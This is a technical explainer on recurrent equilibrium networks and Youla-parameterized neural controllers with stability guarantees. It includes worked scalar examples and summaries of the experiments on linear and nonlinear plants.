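*Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) applies the idea to networks with memory. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) combines a linear system with activation functions, and its neurons may feed into each other as in an implicit network. It is contracting by construction, which means that two copies of the network that receive the same inputs but start with different memories converge to the same behavior.

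With one memory state ξ and one neuron, the network without its input terms is

ξ⁺ = aξ + bw,  v = cξ,  w = φ(v).

Let Δ be the difference between two copies' memory states and Δw the difference between their neuron outputs. The slope restriction says that Δw(cΔ − Δw) ≥ 0, so the copies approach each other if some positive P and λ satisfy

P(aΔ + bΔw)² − PΔ² + 2λΔw(cΔ − Δw) < 0 for all (Δ, Δw) ≠ 0.

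This contains products of unknowns such as Pa² and λc. To remove them, Revay and colleagues multiply the equation for the memory by a number e and the one for the neuron by λ, and treat f = ea, g = eb and h = λc as the unknowns. The inequality then follows from

[ 2e − r, −h, f ; −h, 2λ, g ; f, g, r ] ≻ 0,

with P = e²/r, because e²/r ≥ 2e − r. The activation constraint enters through λ and h. Nothing is lost in this step, since the two sides are equal when e = r.

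This matrix has no required zeros, so it can equal XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity for any X. Suppose training has arrived at

If X = [ 1, 2, 1 ; 0, 1, −1 ; 0, 0, 1 ], then XᵀX = [ 1, 2, 1 ; 2, 5, 1 ; 1, 1, 3 ].

This matrix is already positive definite, so the small addition is unnecessary. Its entries give r = 3, f = 1, g = 1, h = −2, λ = 2.5 and e = 2. The network is therefore ξ⁺ = 0.5ξ + 0.5φ(−0.8ξ). The chords of φ have slopes between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies the difference between two copies of the network by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5.

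With more neurons, the middle block of the matrix also determines how the neurons connect to each other. The formula can make these connections one-way, as in a layered network. Otherwise, it guarantees that the neurons' equations have exactly one solution. An extra term limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which for a system with memory compares the energy of a change in the output with the energy of the change in the input.

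A tighter limit makes a network less sensitive but also less accurate. In 2021, Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict vibrations measured on an F-16 aircraft. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 reduced the prediction error from 30 to 17 percent, but increased the largest sensitivity a search found from 8.8 to 61. An ordinary recurrent network was typically about ten times as sensitive as a REN.

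### Guaranteeing the stability of the loop

A stable network can still destabilize a plant, or fail to stabilize an unstable one. The small-gain test can rule this out only if the plant is stable and the network's gain is small. The Youla parameterization, which Youla and Kučera developed for linear controllers in the 1970s, avoids both restrictions by changing the network's input.

Take the unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, where d is a disturbance, and a base controller that stabilizes it:

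u = −0.7x + v.

The extra input v comes from a system Q, which may be a neural network with memory. Q does not receive x. Its input is the prediction error, which is the measured state minus the value 1.2x + u predicted one step earlier. With an exact model, the prediction error is simply the last disturbance, whatever Q does. Signals therefore travel in one direction, from the disturbance through Q to the state, and

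x⁺ = 0.5x + v + d

is stable for every stable Q. Even a Q with a gain of 1,000 cannot destabilize this loop, because its output never affects its input.

When sensors measure only y = Cx, an observer estimates the state as x̂. The complete controller is

x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂),  u = −Kx̂ + Q(y − Cx̂),

where the matrices K and L make A − BK and A − LC stable. The estimation error x − x̂ evolves according to A − LC and the disturbances alone. The control input cancels because it enters the plant and the observer in the same way, so the loop is again a chain of stable systems.

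The converse also holds: every stabilizing controller has this form. In the scalar example, u = −1.2x corresponds to multiplying the prediction error by −0.5. The weaker controller u = −0.4x corresponds to a Q with memory,

ξ(k) = 0.8ξ(k−1) + s(k),  v(k) = 0.3ξ(k),

where s is the prediction error. For u = −0.1x, which fails to stabilize the plant, the 0.8 becomes 1.1 and Q is unstable. In general, one obtains Q by running the given controller on the observer's model, with the prediction error as the only outside input. This copies the original closed loop under a particular disturbance, so it is stable if the loop is.

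*Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a linear plant, every contracting and Lipschitz Q gives a stabilizing nonlinear controller, and every such controller can be obtained from a Q of this kind. Stabilizing here means that the loop is contracting and has a finite Lipschitz constant from disturbances to states and inputs. The paper also proves that a large enough REN approximates any such Q as closely as desired for inputs of bounded size. Training a REN as Q can therefore come close to any stabilizing controller, and the controller remains stabilizing throughout training.

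### Experiments on exactly known linear plants

In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared this design, which they call Youla-REN, with other trained controllers on a linear model of a cart balancing a pole. The controllers received measurements of only the cart's position and the pole's angle. One task had a quadratic cost, and the other also penalized forces above a limit during random disturbances. Over ten runs, the Youla-REN reached the lowest cost overall in the fewest rounds of training.

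A Youla controller built with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, reached a similar final cost but learned more slowly and had no guarantee. Networks that received the measurements directly and added a correction to the base controller did worse than the same networks in Youla form. A recurrent network trained with the SDP projection of Gu and colleagues seemed to stop improving after its first projection.

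With 20 neurons, each round of training took 0.64 seconds with the projection and 0.03 seconds with the Youla-REN. With 140 neurons, it took 36.8 and 0.18 seconds. The two implementations used partly different software, so the growth in training time with network size is more informative than the ratio at any one size.

The Youla-REN also worked when the training program could only try random changes to the parameters and compare how well the resulting controllers performed. Every controller tried this way stabilizes the system, which matters if the trials take place on a real machine.

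If the objective is convex, the training problem can also become convex. The loop's response depends linearly on the output of Q, so Revay and colleagues fixed a REN with 500 neurons and random internal weights and trained only its output weights. The task was to counter step disturbances without the control signal exceeding 5. The controller reacted strongly to small disturbances and more gently to large ones. A linear Q has to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so the limit at large disturbances also weakened its response to small ones.

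### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the control input may no longer cancel from the prediction error. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, work out when the Youla form still describes exactly the stabilizing controllers, given a suitable base controller and observer:

| Plant | Measurements | Required stability | Controllers in Youla form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of the state | Contraction | Exactly the stabilizing ones |
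| Nonlinear | Full state, without noise | Contraction | Exactly the stabilizing ones |
| Nonlinear | Part of the state | Finite gain | Exactly the stabilizing ones |
| Nonlinear | Part of the state | Contraction | For common observers, all the stabilizing ones and some others |

Their counterexample for the last row is

x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + d,

which is stable without control. The observer is a copy of the plant without the disturbance, and Q returns u = min(2.5 − 5s, 0), where s = x − x̂. Under a constant disturbance of 2, the loop settles at x = −1.44 if it starts with x = 0 and x̂ = −1. If it starts with x = −1 and x̂ = 0, it cycles forever through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

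The absolute value causes this because the difference |x| − |x̂| depends on the values of both states, not only on the distance between them. The control input therefore affects the prediction error, which creates a feedback loop through Q. Predicting each state from the last measured state would avoid the problem here, but a controller can't do that when its sensors don't measure the full state.

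The loop still can't diverge. The estimation error at least halves at every step before the disturbance is added, so a disturbance of at most 2 eventually keeps the error within 4, regardless of Q. Barbara and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which trajectories stay in a tube around the undisturbed trajectory, and the tube's width is proportional to the largest disturbance. A forerunner, *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (2023), did not include disturbances.

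In the related system-level approach, the designer chooses how the state and control input of the closed loop should respond to past disturbances, and the controller recovers those disturbances from its prediction errors. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d, the designer could choose a response in which each disturbance d shifts the state by d for one step, and the input −1.2d then cancels its effect on the next state. *Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) extends this approach to nonlinear plants, using RENs as the free stable system. According to Barbara and colleagues, this result covers all stabilizing controllers but requires full state measurements and guarantees finite gain rather than contraction.

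Barbara and colleagues tested the Youla-REN on a nonlinear plant with three states, using a cost that depended only on the size of the control input. As in the pendulum experiment of Junnarkar and colleagues, the controller that minimizes this cost outputs zero and leaves the plant unstable. The Youla-REN lowered the cost well below that of the base controller and still kept the loop stable in noisy simulations.

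Another experiment used a linear plant with two states and training runs of 100 seconds. The Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. RENs that received the measurements directly never came close to that cost, and some that appeared stable during the training runs diverged in longer tests.

### Model error and the return of the small-gain condition

Suppose the true plant is x⁺ = 1.3x + u + d, but the controller still predicts 1.2x + u. The prediction error is then 0.1x + d. This error depends on x, which depends on the earlier outputs of Q, so Q is now part of a feedback loop.

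With the base controller, the plant becomes x⁺ = 0.6x + v + d. The gain from v to x is 2.5, and the gain from v to the prediction error is 0.25. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the gain of Q is below 4. This limit is exact, because the loop is not stable if Q multiplies the prediction error by 4.

An unmodeled delay can be worse. If the original plant receives each command one step late, the base controller still stabilizes it, but the prediction error now contains the difference between successive commands. The gain from v to the prediction error is then about 3.2, so the small-gain theorem limits the gain of Q to about 0.31.

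A REN can satisfy such limits by construction, because the designer can set its Lipschitz bound to any value. The designer only needs a bound on the gain from v to the prediction error that holds for every plant in the allowed set. In Wang and Manchester (2021), *Youla-REN*, the plant is a cart with a pole of unknown mass between 0.2 and 2 kilograms, and the analysis gave a limit of 60 for Q. After 250 rounds of training, the REN's cost was 0.55 percent above that of optimal linear controllers that know the mass. An LSTM used in place of the REN ended 7.7 percent above the optimal controllers' cost, and 16 percent above it under test conditions outside the training range.

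Barbara and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 with noisy measurements of part of the state and a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kilograms. The Youla-REN was close to optimal over the whole range. An LSTM that added a correction to the base controller performed well for most masses but destabilized the lightest poles, which showed only in runs longer than those used for training. LSTMs without a base controller sometimes reached a similar cost, but they needed many more rounds to do so. They also became unstable in longer runs.

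The experiment also shows why the prediction error is a better input than the measurements, even when the small-gain condition applies. The prediction error depends on Q only through the model error, which is small, whereas the measurements respond to everything Q does. With filters of the same shape, the Youla-REN could have a gain about 230 times as large as that of a REN that received the measurements directly. The directly connected REN and a Youla controller with a linear Q both had much higher costs than the Youla-REN.

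Without such a limit, the guarantee applies only to the exact model. The two-state plant from the previous experiment is a well-known example of this danger because its optimal controller can have arbitrarily small gain and phase margins. A network that comes close to the optimum is probably fragile too, but Barbara and colleagues did not test theirs on a perturbed plant.

### What the method requires and excludes

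The designer has to supply a model of the plant and a controller that already stabilizes it. For a nonlinear plant with unmeasured states, the observer's error must also decay for any control input, and Barbara and colleagues describe the need for a good observer as the method's drawback. The projection method of Junnarkar and colleagues does not need a stabilizing base controller.

Finding a base controller is hard if the plant is unknown and unstable. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that identifying a plant with n states from a single run takes at least n steps, during which the state can grow exponentially. It proposes identifying and stabilizing only the unstable part of the plant. This stabilizes the full plant if the stable part satisfies a condition similar to the small-gain condition.

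The Youla form covers all globally stabilizing controllers, but it excludes those that stabilize the plant only locally, including useful ones for unstable plants with limited actuators. One example, from *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, is u = −1.5x clipped to [−1, 1], which outperforms all linear controllers on the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u. It stabilizes this plant only for |x| < 2, so no stable Q produces it.

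A Youla controller for such a plant must be able to command inputs of any size. Wang and colleagues therefore included the force limit in their experiments only as a penalty in the cost function. If a real motor clips the command, the guarantee no longer holds, and the engineer again needs a local certificate with a region of attraction.
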